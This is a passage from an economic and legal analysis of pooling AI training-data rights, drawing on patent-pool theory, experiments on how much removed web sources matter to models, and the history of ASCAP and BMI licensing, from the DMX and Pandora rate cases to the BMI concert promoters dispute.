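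An antitrust authority seldom knows which of these fears applies. Lerner and Tirole propose letting members license independently as well as through the pool. If the pool in the example charges 90 and gives each owner 45, one owner could offer its collection separately for 60. The developer would accept, because it would gain 20 (80 − 60) instead of the 10 it gains from the pool (100 − 90). The other owner would have to respond, and competition would bring the total price back to 40. If each collection were useless without the other, a separate offer would attract nobody, and the pool would survive.

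In the model, independent licensing never disturbs a pool that lowers the price, and with two owners it always undoes a pool that raises the price. With more than two, Lerner and Tirole show that a harmful pool can collapse, but not that it must. Imagine 100 websites, any 99 of which are almost as useful as all 100, though no single site is enough to train a model. An owner who leaves the pool can offer developers little in place of the pool's licence, so developers benefit only if many owners offer cheap licences at the same time.

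This result is awkward for training data, which comes from very many owners. The model also assumes that making a deal costs nothing, and with a million owners that cost may be the main obstacle. Gilbert mentions further safeguards, such as a cap on what members may charge for separate licences, but these would need more supervision than a right to license independently.

In *The Design of Patent Pools*, Lerner, Strojwas and Tirole (2005) examined 63 pools and found that pools of complementary patents were more likely to let members license independently. If a data pool forbids independent licensing, buyers have some reason to suspect that its members would otherwise compete.

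### What models lose without a source

The best evidence suggests that sources of general web text are close substitutes. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, started with a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site whose robots.txt file barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8 percent. They then trained small language models, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) each. The average score on ten general tests was 42.5 with the full collection and 42.8 without the blocked sites. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4 percent of the text, the average was 42.6.

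These differences look like noise. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so other pages evidently made up for the missing ones, partly because some had republished the same material. The share of documents containing a long passage that matched the *New York Times* fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent when the blocked sites were removed.

On one of the experiment's tests, however, all the models scored about the same as random guessing, so that test could hardly have revealed a loss. Much larger models may also learn more from rare material, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether their result holds at that scale.

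Specialist text was harder to replace. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without blocked medical sites. Including the medical sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a test of public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter experiment with 100 billion tokens in all, including them slightly lowered the first score and barely raised the second. Perhaps a model needs a lot of general text before it can benefit from specialist text, which would make the two kinds of text complements, but one comparison is weak evidence for this.

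For news, the results were weaker than publishers might hope. Adding blocked news sites back did not improve answers to questions based on Reuters articles. On 1,000 questions about facts in *New York Times* articles, the model trained on everything got 28.9 percent right, and the one trained without the blocked sites got 27.5 percent. Fan and colleagues treat this as a real loss of knowledge, but a gap of 14 questions could easily be due to chance. None of these tests measures the value of a live feed, which supplies current news that an old archive cannot. However, several newspapers may report the same event and so compete to supply it.

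A small source can matter a lot when text is scarce. *PashtoCorp* (2026) reports an experiment that left out one type of source at a time from a collection of Pashto text. Wikipedia supplied only 0.7 percent of the documents, but without it the model's score for recognizing names fell from about 20 percent to 10.3 percent. Web pages supplied just over half the documents, and leaving them out raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.06 to 6.58. The training runs were very short, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

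Books may be hard to replace as well. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports worse perplexity when a model's further training left out Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books. Because the experiment removed the whole collection, it shows that books are useful but doesn't show that any one publisher's books are necessary.

### More data and synthetic data

Extra data helps less as a collection grows. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe this pattern as a power law, which other researchers found experimentally. Suppose ten times as much text cuts a model's avoidable error by a fifth. A developer with 1 billion pages then needs 9 billion more for the first cut and another 90 billion for the second. An archive that would noticeably improve a small collection may add almost nothing to a large one. Large general archives are therefore substitutes at the margin, although a developer with no text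 could not train a model.

Quality limits this kind of substitution. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) compares Portuguese models trained on about 46 billion tokens each. Those trained on educational web pages clearly outperformed one trained on the remaining pages. A mixture of educational pages and AI-written text also did well, so AI-written text could apparently replace some human writing without much harm.

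Results in medicine are mixed. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports further training of Apertus, an open language model, on a medical collection that included synthetic data. The 8-billion-parameter version's average score on four medical tests rose from 46.49 to 49.81, but its score on PubMedQA, which draws on biomedical research, fell from 74.3 to 71.4. PubMedQA was also the test on which Fan and colleagues saw a gain from real medical publishers' text. The models and training methods differed, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's view that synthetic data cannot fully replace real data in unusual cases and new fields. They also note that free public datasets hold down the price of commercial data by giving buyers an alternative.

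### Which pools the theory favours

The theoretical case for pooling is clearest for rights that a developer cannot use separately, such as the rights in a song and its recording. Copyright law can also turn substitutes into complements. Before training, a developer can replace a website whose owner charges too much with another. After training on a million sites, it cannot easily remove one, and if training infringes copyright, any of the owners might sue. A pool that settled all their claims at once could therefore cost the developer less than separate settlements, for the reason Cournot gave.

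Pooling is also well justified for very small owners, because most of them would otherwise sell nothing. Their pages are probably close substitutes, so the risk that a pool will raise prices grows with its share of the available text. A pool with nearly all of the web could charge far more than its members could separately, and their freedom to license independently might not prevent this.

The case for pooling is weakest for large general news publishers that sell only their archives. Developers can afford to contract with each publisher, and the available evidence suggests that they can replace much of the text. Pooling might still help the publishers bargain with a powerful buyer, but that is a different argument from Cournot's.

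It is unclear how pooling would affect the price of specialist publishers' data, because scarce collections are not necessarily complements. The only archive of its kind can command a high price without a pool, and combining it with an unrelated archive may hardly change the total price. Two medical publishers might cover different diseases, in which case a developer may want both, or they might publish largely the same textbooks.

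A developer or an independent laboratory could test whether two collections replace each other or make each other more useful by training four otherwise identical models: one with neither collection, one with each alone, and one with both. Suppose the model with neither scores 60 on a medical test and either collection alone raises the score to 64. If both together raise it to 72, each makes the other more useful. If they raise it only to 65, they largely replace each other. Removing one source at a time is not enough, because two identical archives would each appear worthless even if losing both would seriously harm the model.

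Training four large models would be expensive. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing samples of data on small models and extrapolating to larger ones, but lists the reliability of such estimates across different kinds of data and tasks as an open problem. The answer may also vary between buyers. In the economic model of *Selling Training Data* (2026), what a developer's existing model has already learned affects which additional data are worth buying.

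To predict the effect on price, the laboratory would also have to put a money value on the improvements. It could then add up what the developer would lose by dropping each collection alone, and compare the sum with the pool's price. In Gilbert's example the sum is 40, so a pool charging 90 would be exploiting the loss of competition. Sales records would provide a further check. If developers buy more from other publishers when one raises its fee, the collections are substitutes, and if they buy less, the collections are complements. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that nobody has yet measured how strongly data sources substitute for or complement other inputs to AI, and such measurements are difficult because most deals are secret.

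## Keeping owners free to license on their own

Lerner and Tirole's safeguard against an overpriced pool is to let members sell separately as well. This safeguard has applied to ASCAP in some form since 1941. A buyer who finds the collective's fee too high can go to the owners instead. How much this limits the fee depends on how many owners the buyer would have to deal with and whether the collective charges less after each separate deal.

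### What the decrees require

ASCAP's current decree, the Southern District of New York's *Second Amended Final Judgment* of 2001, allows ASCAP to hold only nonexclusive performance rights. It also bars ASCAP from interfering when a member grants a nonexclusive licence, directly or through an agent other than a performing rights organisation. BMI's members have slightly less freedom. According to the decree text quoted in the Second Circuit's *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. DMX Inc* (2012), BMI must permit a direct licence when all of a song's writers and publishers ask for it in writing, so one reluctant co-writer could presumably prevent it.

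Collectives have some reason to prefer exclusive rights, since buyers then can't license the same works elsewhere. In May 2016 the government asked the court to hold ASCAP in contempt over about 150 agreements that gave it such rights, though the *Proposed Settlement Agreement and Order* in that case describes the breach only as alleged. BMI (2019), in comments to the Department of Justice, notes that radio stations sued Global Music Rights, which has no consent decree, alleging that it took exclusive rights in practice.

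A buyer gains little from licensing music directly from an ASCAP member if it must still pay the collective for everything. ASCAP must therefore offer broadcasters a per-programme licence, which charges only for programmes containing ASCAP music that the station has not licensed elsewhere. Some online services and background music suppliers can get a similar licence for segments of their business if they can track their music use accurately enough. ASCAP must also try to give users a "genuine choice" between licences. For a typical user, the charges for all programmes with ASCAP music should add up to roughly the fee for a blanket licence. The Department of Justice also intended the 2001 amendments to make direct licensing easier.

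An adjustable-fee blanket licence covers the whole catalogue, but its price falls as direct licences cover more of the music the user plays. It usually includes a minimum fee that pays for the collective's services even if the user licenses every song directly.

Suppose a television station has ten programmes, all with ASCAP music, and its blanket fee would be $20,000. A per-programme licence would cost about $2,000 per programme. An adjustable-fee licence might have a floor of $4,000 and charge up to $16,000 more for the music. Suppose also that the station buys direct licences for 40 percent of the ASCAP music it plays.

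| Licence | Fee to ASCAP before the direct deals | Fee to ASCAP after them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blanket | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Per-programme, deals cover all the music in four programmes | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Per-programme, deals cover some of the music in every programme | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Adjustable-fee blanket | $20,000 | $13,600 |

These figures leave out administrative charges and what the station pays the owners. The per-programme licence suits a station that controls all the music in a programme, because a single unlicensed song restores the full $2,000 fee unless the song is ambient or incidental. The adjustable fee gives the station some credit for every direct deal.

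### When going to the owners is a real option

Suppose the owners of the station's music would together accept $12,000 for direct licences. The station could save $8,000 by leaving ASCAP, less the cost of making the deals. At $100 a contract, signing 20 owners would cost $2,000, and ASCAP would have to lower its fee or lose the customer. If there were 2,000 owners, signing them would cost $200,000, so ASCAP could safely ignore a threat to leave.

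The station can still try to replace part of the catalogue by dealing directly with one owner, whose songs might make up 5 percent of the ASCAP music it plays. If the station has an ordinary blanket licence, that deal saves it nothing, so it has no reason to pay for one. Under the adjustable fee the same deal saves $800, so the two sides can agree on any price under $800 that also covers the cost of the contract. The right to license directly is of little use to a buyer facing thousands of owners unless the collective's fee falls with each deal.

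The adjustable fee also partly answers Justice Stevens's objection that a songwriter cannot win business by charging less. An owner can now offer a discount for more plays, and the user keeps part of the saving.

### How DMX lowered its blanket fee

DMX supplied background music to restaurants, shops and hotels. It used about 150,000 songs a year, controlled by more than 14,000 publishers. It chose songs for their genre and mood, so it could often replace one with another. In 2006 it began to license songs directly, with help from Music Reports, a company that handles licences in bulk. DMX offered publishers a share of $25 a year per customer location, in proportion to how often it played their songs. To attract Sony, one of the largest publishers, it added an advance of $2.4 million and an administrative payment of $300,000.

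By late 2010 DMX had signed 850 direct licences, but it still needed ASCAP and BMI for the rest of its music. ASCAP first offered a flat fee with no discount for direct licences, according to the Department of Justice. It later proposed, as an alternative, a fixed credit of $230,000 a year against a fee of about $3.4 million, with a $25,000 handling charge. The credit would not have grown if DMX had signed more publishers.

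BMI accepted that it had to offer an adjustable fee because it had lost that argument in a 2001 case. Although buyers had won the right to such a licence, Muzak, the largest background music company, settled for a flat fee in 2004, and most of its competitors did the same, as the Department of Justice told the court.

DMX did not settle, and the judges who set ASCAP's and BMI's fees both adopted its approach. ASCAP's fee was $13.74 per location per year if DMX had no direct licences and $3 if it licensed all the ASCAP music directly. If it licensed half directly, it would pay $8.37. BMI's fee ranged from $18.91 to $8.66 on the same basis. ASCAP had asked for $41.21, rising to $49, and BMI for $41.81.

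The Second Circuit upheld both decisions in 2012. ASCAP had argued that its decree did not mention adjustable-fee licences. The court answered that the decree allowed other forms of licence, and that an adjustable-fee licence was still a blanket licence with the fee calculated differently. Without the adjustment, DMX would have paid twice for the same songs, and background music companies would have had less reason to license directly.

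The direct licences also lowered DMX's starting fee, before any discount, because the judges used their price as evidence of what the remaining songs were worth. This part of the decision is more debatable because the judges left Sony's advance out of that price, treating it as a cost of entering the market. Sony signed only after DMX offered extra money, so the $25 pool may understate what a large publisher would have demanded.

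The floor addresses a reasonable complaint from the collectives. In comments to the Department of Justice, ASCAP (2019) argued that exclusive rights can stop people from benefiting from a joint investment without contributing to it. A member that licenses directly still benefits from the collective's song lists and monitoring. Under the DMX formula, a user with many direct licences still helps pay for these services.

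ASCAP listed many other users that license directly, including hundreds of local television stations and the sports network ESPN. Facebook and Amazon had each signed licenses with thousands of independent publishers, with help from intermediaries. These examples support Judge Newman's expectation in 1984 that brokers would appear if enough buyers wanted them. However, ASCAP was arguing for an end to its decree, and its examples are mostly large companies or broadcasters that can plan their music in advance. A bar whose band takes requests would find direct licensing much harder.

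### The attempt to withdraw digital rights only

Large publishers hoped to charge more through direct deals, which DMX had used to pay less. Their main target was Pandora, an internet radio service that adapts its stations to each listener.

In 2010 the publisher EMI warned ASCAP that it might leave altogether. ASCAP responded in April 2011 by allowing partial withdrawal, which let members remove their songs from its licences to online services but keep them in its licences to everyone else. EMI withdrew its online rights the following month, and Sony and Universal did so in 2013. Judge Denise Cote found in *In re Petition of Pandora Media, Inc* (Southern District of New York, 2014) that the withdrawing publishers controlled about half of ASCAP's music.

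The publishers complained mainly that Pandora paid over half its revenue to record companies and only about 4 percent for the songs themselves. They blamed the decrees, which required ASCAP and BMI to license anyone who asked, so neither could refuse Pandora and hold out for more. Litigation over fees was also expensive. ASCAP's chairman, the songwriter Paul Williams, thought the publishers' deals would help other members too, by giving ASCAP evidence of a higher market price.

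Many songwriters were less enthusiastic. ASCAP divided royalties equally between writers and publishers under published rules, and writers feared that publishers would be less open about the money or keep advances for themselves. A publisher could also remove a song from ASCAP's online licences even if its writer had chosen to belong to ASCAP. The remaining members would have to pay more of the society's costs.

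The withdrawing publishers gave up very little. They could rejoin whenever they liked, and ASCAP distributed the money from their direct deals for a reduced fee. At Sony's urging, ASCAP changed the rules again in December 2012 so that publishers could let it handle the online services paying less than $5,000 a year, since they did not have the staff to track thousands of small users. They could now negotiate with Pandora themselves and leave the small services to ASCAP.

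Pandora had built its service on the understanding that it could license everything in ASCAP's catalogue. In September 2012 it learned that Sony's songs would leave the catalogue at the end of the year. It repeatedly asked Sony for a list of the songs so that it could remove them if the talks failed. With the list, removal would have taken about a week. Sony did not supply it, and ASCAP would not without Sony's permission. ASCAP also rejected a licence that its own staff had negotiated with Pandora, after Sony had threatened to sue and Universal had urged it to hold out. Pandora could either shut down, risk enormous damages for infringement, or accept Sony's terms. It agreed to pay Sony 25 percent more than the prevailing rate.

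Universal later gave Pandora a list, but under a confidentiality agreement that barred Pandora from using it to remove songs. Cote found that ASCAP, Sony and Universal "did not act as if they were competitors with each other". In the publishers' favor, EMI had earlier negotiated amicably and accepted ASCAP's existing rate, so direct negotiation did not always bring threats or higher prices. Sony's conduct also does not prove that the old rate was fair. The Southern District of New York took no position on whether Sony and Pandora would have reached a fair price if Pandora had received the list in time.

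The courts stopped partial withdrawal for a narrower reason. The year before, Cote (2013) held in *In re Petition of Pandora Media, Inc.* that ASCAP's catalogue consists of works. If ASCAP could license a song to a radio station, the song was in the catalogue, and ASCAP had to license it to Pandora too. ASCAP objected that copyright owners may divide their rights and grant each part separately. Cote replied that the decree did not directly restrict the owners but did place further limits on ASCAP.

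The Second Circuit's *Pandora Media, Inc. v. American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (2015) affirmed that decision. Publishers could license works through ASCAP or withdraw them, but they could not have ASCAP license the same works to some eligible users and refuse others. The Department of Justice agreed, adding that an owner could place some songs with ASCAP and license others itself. The Department also reported fears that partial withdrawal would leave buyers without enough information and let publishers coordinate price increases. Cote had found much the same in Pandora's case.

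None of this affected ordinary direct licensing. Pandora could still make a deal with Sony while Sony's songs remained in ASCAP, and the Southern District of New York set terms for an adjustable-fee licence from BMI in *Broadcast Music Inc. v. Pandora Media Inc* (2015). A nonexclusive member that licenses directly becomes a second seller of its songs, so a buyer can still get them from the collective if direct talks fail. The buyer loses that option if the member partially withdraws, because the collective can no longer sell it those songs.

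The publishers replied, correctly, that no buyer will pay an owner more than the collective charges for the same songs. A collective price that is too low therefore also holds down the price of direct deals. Nonexclusivity protects buyers when a collective charges too much, but it does not help owners when the collective charges too little.

### Selling directly to one developer

A newspaper in a training data pool could follow the same rule. It could license its archive directly to one developer while keeping it in the pool, but it could not tell the pool to refuse that developer. It could also put only its older articles in the pool and license recent ones itself, because the pool would still offer the same articles to every developer. An exclusive licence to one developer would take the archive out of the pool altogether.

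The pool would need a way to reduce its fee after such a deal. A radio service can count plays, but nobody can reliably measure how much of a trained model's value came from one newspaper. The pool and the developer could instead base the reduction on the newspaper's share of the pool's text in the training set. Suppose the full licence costs $10 million, including a floor of $2 million, and direct deals cover 30 percent of the pool's text. The developer would save 30 percent of the $8 million above the floor and pay $7.6 million. The two sides would have to agree on how to count text that the developer uses several times, and the developer would have to disclose the contents of its training set, probably to an independent auditor.

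A licence modelled on the per-programme licence would be less useful. If the pool charged for each model that contained any of its text the developer had not licensed directly, a single page could trigger the full fee. A developer that puts nearly all its data into one large model would save nothing by licensing most of the pool directly.

Pandora's experience also suggests that a pool should publish a complete, machine-readable list of its works and announce withdrawals well before they take effect. A radio service can stop playing a withdrawn song, but a developer that learns too late that a work has left the pool may have to retrain its model.

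### When large owners leave and small ones remain

Suppose three large publishers and thousands of small websites form a pool. Each publisher supplies a sixth of the text, the websites together supply the other half, and members share the revenue in those proportions. Assume first that developers need all of the text, perhaps because they have already trained on it and want protection from lawsuits. Demand is again Q = 12 − P, and licensing costs nothing. A publisher that leaves withdraws its works from the pool completely and sets its own price.

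| Publishers that have left | Total price | Licences sold | Revenue of each publisher outside | Revenue of each publisher inside | Revenue of all the small sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | – | 6 | 18 |
| One | 8 | 4 | 16 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| Two | 9 | 3 | 9 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| Three | 9.6 | 2.4 | 5.76 | – | 5.76 |

The first publisher to leave raises its revenue from 6 to 16. The second then earns 9 by leaving, compared with 3.2 if it stays, and the third earns 5.76 by leaving, compared with 2.25. Once all three have left, each earns slightly less than it did in the pool, the small sites have lost about two-thirds of their revenue, and developers pay much more. Partial withdrawal would have the same effect on the developers it targeted. If the publishers could sell directly but had to keep their works in the pool, developers could still buy everything for 6, and no publisher would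 gain by demanding more.

The result changes if developers can manage without the small sites. Suppose one large publisher holds half the text in a pool and small sites hold the rest. The publisher's half is worth 95 to a developer, the small sites' half is worth 40, and both together are worth 100. The pool charges 90 and splits it equally between the publisher and the small sites. If the publisher leaves, it can charge up to 60, because its archive adds that much value to the small sites' text. The small sites' text adds only 5 to the publisher's, so they can charge only 5. The publisher earns 60 instead of 45, the developer pays 65 instead of 90, and the small sites' revenue falls from 45 to 5.

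In this second case, the departure weakens the pool so much that it hardly threatens competition. It also leaves the small sites to cover the pool's fixed costs alone. If running the pool costs 4, they keep only 1 of what this developer pays. They would have been better off giving the large publisher a bigger share to keep it in the pool. A pool that pays by the page is prone to this problem because some pages are worth much more than others.

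A ban on partial withdrawal may also be less effective at keeping members in a data pool than it was at keeping them in ASCAP. Music publishers needed ASCAP to collect from thousands of restaurants, shops and small online services, so leaving completely would have been costly. A large news publisher deals with far fewer developers and could license to the important ones itself. If it must choose between joining for every buyer and staying out, it may well stay out.

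A pool with many small customers could enforce the strict rule, since large owners would want access to those customers. A pool that serves only a few large developers might have to allow partial withdrawal to attract large owners. It could avoid the worst features of ASCAP's version by publishing the list of withdrawn works months ahead, charging departing owners the full cost of any services they keep using, and making them wait before they return. It should also keep the terms of its members' direct deals confidential from one another, since the owners who leave are supposed to compete.

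## Licences on request and fees set by a court

The publishers that tried to withdraw from ASCAP's online licences blamed their low fees on the duty to license anyone who applies. That duty takes away a seller's best threat, refusing to license. The copyright owners' income then depends on how quickly and how well a judge can set a price without an ordinary market as a guide.

### From application to final fee

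A user requests a licence by writing to the society. BMI then has 90 days to name the fee it considers reasonable, according to a Second Circuit opinion reproduced in BMI's *Appendix* (2026). The user may play the songs while it waits for the answer and while the two sides negotiate, without paying anything yet.

If BMI and a user can't agree on a fee, either may ask the rate court to set one. ASCAP's decree is similar, and Noti-Victor and Tang note that a user can go to court if the parties haven't agreed within 60 days of the user's request. The society must prove that its proposed fee is reasonable. If it can't, the judge uses all the evidence to set a fee that may differ from both sides' proposals.

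A full case can take years, so BMI's decree lets either side ask for an interim fee. Both the interim and final fees apply from the date of the application. For example, a streaming service might pay an interim fee of $1 million a year for four years. If the court then sets the final fee at $1.5 million a year, the service owes another $2 million, and if the court sets it at $800,000 a year, BMI owes the service a refund of $800,000.

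BMI's decree does not mention interest on such shortfalls. In a dispute with concert promoters, Judge Louis Stanton refused to award any. The Second Circuit held that he could refuse, but sent both the fee and the question of interest back to him. A user that expects the final fee to be higher can therefore gain from delay, because it keeps the difference until the case ends.

Until 2018, one judge heard all of ASCAP's fee disputes and another heard all of BMI's, and each also supervised that society's decree. The Music Modernization Act, a federal law passed that year, assigns each new fee dispute at random to a different judge of the same court. A new judge has no settled views from earlier cases but has to learn an unusual market from scratch, and the parties probably find the outcome harder to predict. The concert dispute began shortly before the law passed, so it stayed with Stanton,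 who supervised BMI's decree.

The procedure would be riskier for training data. A developer cannot easily remove text from a trained model, so it would have to commit before it knew the price. The owners would also take a risk, because they would hand over the whole archive at the start and a start-up might go bankrupt before the final judgment. A data pool would be wise to insist on an interim fee before training begins, with some of the money in escrow, and a developer would want a ceiling on the final fee. An author who objects on principle to a particular developer would have to stay out of the pool, because the pool could not refuse that developer.

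### Treating similar users alike

ASCAP may not charge different fees to "similarly situated" users, which the decree defines as users in the same industry that run similar businesses and use music in similar ways and with similar frequency. As Noti-Victor and Tang explain, a fee set by the court applies only to the user that asked for it, but the society must then offer the same fee to similar users, so one lawsuit can change the price for a whole industry. Each user would prefer that another user pay for the lawsuit, which is one reason trade associations often negotiate for their members.

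The definition leaves room for argument even in music, and it would leave more in AI. If two developers trained on the same newspaper archive, one to build a general chatbot and the other to build a search tool for lawyers, a pool could plausibly treat them as similar or not. The pool would do better to define its classes of developer before it signs its first large contract, because afterwards the largest customer will have a strong reason to call itself unique and keep its discount. Much of a licensing system's effect on new developers would depend on how the pool defined these classes.

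### How a court finds a reasonable fee

The court looks for the licence's fair market value, the price two independent parties would agree on if both wanted a deal. The Second Circuit acknowledged in its 2026 opinion that this is a strange task. Judges have no competitive market in blanket licences to observe. In such a market, the price would fall to the cost of serving one more customer. That cost is about zero for songs that already exist, and a price of zero would leave songwriters unpaid. When a large society faces a large group of buyers, economic theory also predicts only a range of possible prices.

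All of this applies to training data. Supplying an existing archive to one more developer costs almost nothing, and a pool might have only a few important customers.

In practice, judges look for benchmarks, meaning licences that the same or similar parties negotiated in the past. Under the test the Second Circuit used in the DMX case, the judge asks whether the earlier licence covered a comparable right, whether the parties and their economic circumstances were similar, and whether the licence came from a sufficiently competitive market. The judge then adjusts the price for any remaining differences.

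The economist Catherine Tucker, BMI's expert in the concert case, made three such adjustments. Some licences charged different rates for small and large venues, so she first converted each licence's rates into a single percentage of revenue. She then allowed for how much of the music each society controlled. If a promoter pays ASCAP $5 for a concert that uses twice as many BMI songs as ASCAP songs, it should be willing to pay BMI $10. Finally, she lowered the percentages because BMI wanted to apply them to a wider range of revenue.

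Scaling up the fee for a small licence to price a large one also magnifies any error. Stanton estimated that Global Music Rights had about 4.5 percent of the market and BMI about 45 percent, so a fee paid to the smaller society had to be multiplied by about ten. The promoters' expert calculated that a difference of four percentage points in the smaller society's estimated share doubled the implied BMI fee. A judge who tried to price a pool of a million websites from one newspaper's contract would face the same problem.

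The revenue base, the income to which the percentage applies, can matter more than the percentage. MobiTV supplied television and music to phone companies, which resold them to their customers. According to Noti-Victor and Tang, ASCAP wanted to start from the phone companies' revenue, more than $54 billion, and adjust it for how much customers used the service, giving a fee of about $41 million for 2003 to 2011. MobiTV proposed starting mainly from the wholesale price of the programmes, giving a fee of $301,258 for 2003 to 2009. Judge Denise Cote adopted MobiTV's approach in 2010, partly because songwriters had not contributed the technology that delivered their songs.

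The Second Circuit had viewed songwriters' claims more generously in an earlier case about music channels on cable television, reasoning that subscribers pay the retail price because they want the music, rather than to pay for laying cable. A chatbot is closer to MobiTV's phone plans, since its customers pay for help with code, sums and letters as well as for anything the model learned from newspapers.

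### What Pandora and the concert promoters paid

Pandora asked Cote for a fee of 1.7 percent of its revenue for 2011 to 2015. ASCAP wanted 1.85 percent for the first two years, 2.5 percent for 2013 and 3 percent after that. Cote set 1.85 percent for all five years. She refused to treat Pandora's success as a reason for a higher fee, and attributed much of that success to Pandora's own innovations. She also took into account that the service might promote sales of music elsewhere. This consideration might count against an AI developer whose products replace the works they were trained on.

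In 2015 Stanton set BMI's fee from Pandora at 2.5 percent of revenue, the figure BMI had asked for. That was about a third higher than the 1.85 percent Cote had set for ASCAP, although the two societies have similar shares of the market. The judges sat on the same court and used the same general method, but they disagreed, mainly about the benchmarks. Cote distrusted the direct deals that Sony and Universal had reached with Pandora, while Stanton accepted later direct deals as evidence of what the music was worth.

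The concert case shows how laborious it can be for a court to set a fee. The North American Concert Promoters Association had held BMI licences since 1998. Its members paid 0.3 percent of ticket revenue at venues with fewer than 10,000 seats and 0.15 percent at larger ones, or about 0.21 percent overall. BMI ended the licence in 2013, and the two sides agreed on an interim fee in 2014 while they negotiated. BMI went to court in 2018. For the period from July 2018, it eventually asked for 0.8 percent of a much wider revenue base that included service charges, luxury boxes, VIP packages and sponsorship.

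After a five-week trial, Stanton ruled in March 2023. He accepted BMI's proposal for 2014 to mid-2018 almost entirely. For mid-2018 to 2022 he set a fee of 0.5 percent and included everything BMI had asked for except sponsorship and advertising. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court overturns BMI rate hike on concert promoters* puts the increase in the rate at 138 percent. These were some of the benchmarks that the parties fought over, after Tucker's adjustment for each society's share of the music:

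| Licence | Rate |
|---|---|
| BMI and the association, 2006 | 0.21% |
| ASCAP and the association, 2020–2021 | 0.27% |
| SESAC and the association, 2019–2024 | 0.40% |
| ASCAP and promoters outside the association, 2021 | 0.43% |
| SESAC and promoters outside the association, 2021 | 0.59% |
| Global Music Rights and individual promoters, 2015–2018 | 0.63% |
| The British society PRS, from June 2020 | 1.81% |

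Stanton rejected the foreign licences because BMI had not shown that the parties or the economic circumstances were similar. A court would probably reject prices from countries with different copyright rules for the same reason if owners of training data relied on them.

In February 2026 the Second Circuit vacated the decision and told Stanton to set the fees again. It objected first to the wider revenue base. All twelve American licences that Stanton had considered used the face value of tickets, and the court held that a judge needs a compelling reason to impose a term that appears in none of the benchmarks. The new base would also have been hard to calculate. Most luxury boxes are sold by the year and cover sports as well as concerts, and VIP customers pay extra for things other than the music, such as food or a backstage pass.

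BMI argued that promoters could manipulate the narrow base. Live Nation and AEG, the two companies that dominate the association, also own the ticket sellers Ticketmaster and AXS, so they could keep face values down and collect more in service fees. The court replied that BMI could make up the loss by negotiating a higher percentage. A higher percentage can offset manipulation that BMI can see before it signs, but not changes that a promoter makes afterward. An AI developer could similarly shrink its royalty base by bundling its model with office software and assigning most of the price to the software.

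The court also found that Stanton had not explained how he got from the benchmarks to 0.5 percent. It inferred that he had given too much weight to SESAC and Global Music Rights, which are not bound by consent decrees and can refuse to sell licences, and too little to the licences that the association had negotiated with BMI and ASCAP.

The Second Circuit's treatment of other promoters is less convincing. Stanton had used their licences as benchmarks because they compete with the association's members at smaller venues. The court answered that paying noticeably more indicated that these promoters were not in a similar position. By that reasoning, a buyer that once won a discount through its size can cite the discount as proof that it deserves one. A court that applied the same reasoning to training data would take the largest developers' bargaining power as given and limit what the pool could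 charge them without asking whether they already paid too little.

As an illustration, the court averaged the four closest benchmarks in the table: the rates of BMI, ASCAP and SESAC with the association, and those of Global Music Rights, which the court thought might not qualify. The average was 0.38 percent, or 0.33 percent if BMI and ASCAP counted double. On $1 million of ticket sales, BMI would receive $2,100 at the association's old rate, at least $5,000 at Stanton's rate, and $3,300 or $3,800 at the court's averages. BMI (2026) disagreed with much of the opinion but welcomed the court's agreement that judges may consider free-market rates.

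*Certificate of Word Count*, by BMI's lawyer (Blatt, 2026), records a petition to the U.S. Supreme Court on 20 August 2026. The promoters' lawyer waived a response six days later (Gass, 2026), when the final fee for concerts held in 2014 was still unknown.

### Delay, low fees and the threat of court

The complaint about delay is hard to rebut. Some of the twelve years went to private negotiation, and BMI did not send its final proposal until December 2020, but by August 2026 the case had been in court for almost eight years. The sums at issue do not explain the delay. For the first four and a half years, the promoters' expert valued BMI's proposal at about 0.28 percent of ticket revenue, while the association offered 0.23 percent, a difference of $500 on $1 million of tickets. Songwriters received some money through interim payments, but an AI developer may replace its models several times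 in eight years, and neither it nor the copyright owners could plan around a fee set so late. A court or arbitrator setting fees for training data would need a firm deadline.

BMI also complains that the system keeps fees too low. After winning in 2023, it celebrated the end of "decades of below-market rates", Music Business Worldwide reports. The benchmarks give this some support, since Global Music Rights obtained three times as much as BMI had for an equivalent share of the music. But Global Music Rights can refuse a licence, so its rates may be too high. Promoters seldom know in advance which songs an artist will play, so they need a licence from every society, and disputing a small society's small fee may cost more than it saves. The gap alone therefore does not show whether BMI's rates were too low or Global Music Rights' were too high.

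A better argument is that low fees can perpetuate themselves. Judges start from the parties' past agreements, which the parties reached knowing that a judge might otherwise set the fee. If an early fee was too low or too high, later fees may repeat the error. Training data has very little price history, so the first few decisions would influence fees for an unusually long time.

Noti-Victor and Tang counted 16 rate decisions, 12 involving ASCAP and 4 involving BMI, the earliest from 1989. The court set a rate at or near the user's proposal in just under 40 percent of them, and between the two sides' proposals in just under 30 percent. It adopted the society's figure outright in only two. Their count omits Stanton's Pandora decision, which also adopted the society's figure.

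These numbers do not prove that the court favours users. Two of the 16 decisions concerned whether the user owed a fee at all, and two set only interim fees. A fee near the user's figure may also mean the society asked for far too much. In one of the interim decisions, YouTube offered $79,500 for the period up to the end of 2008, and ASCAP wanted $12 million. For a slightly longer period, the judge set a fee of $1.61 million, about 20 times YouTube's offer and less than a seventh of ASCAP's demand.

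Noti-Victor and Tang defend the system on the ground that few disputes reach a decision. Neither side can predict what a judge will do, so both have a reason to settle, and the threat of court restrains a society even when nobody sues. Users and societies have agreed the terms of far more licences than courts have set. But users may also settle because they cannot afford a trial. Muzak accepted a flat fee although others had won the right to an adjustable one, and a restaurant has even less reason to hire an economist. The threat of court is most credible when it comes from a large company or a trade association, while smaller users depend on the duty to treat similar users alike.

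### What a training fee could be based on

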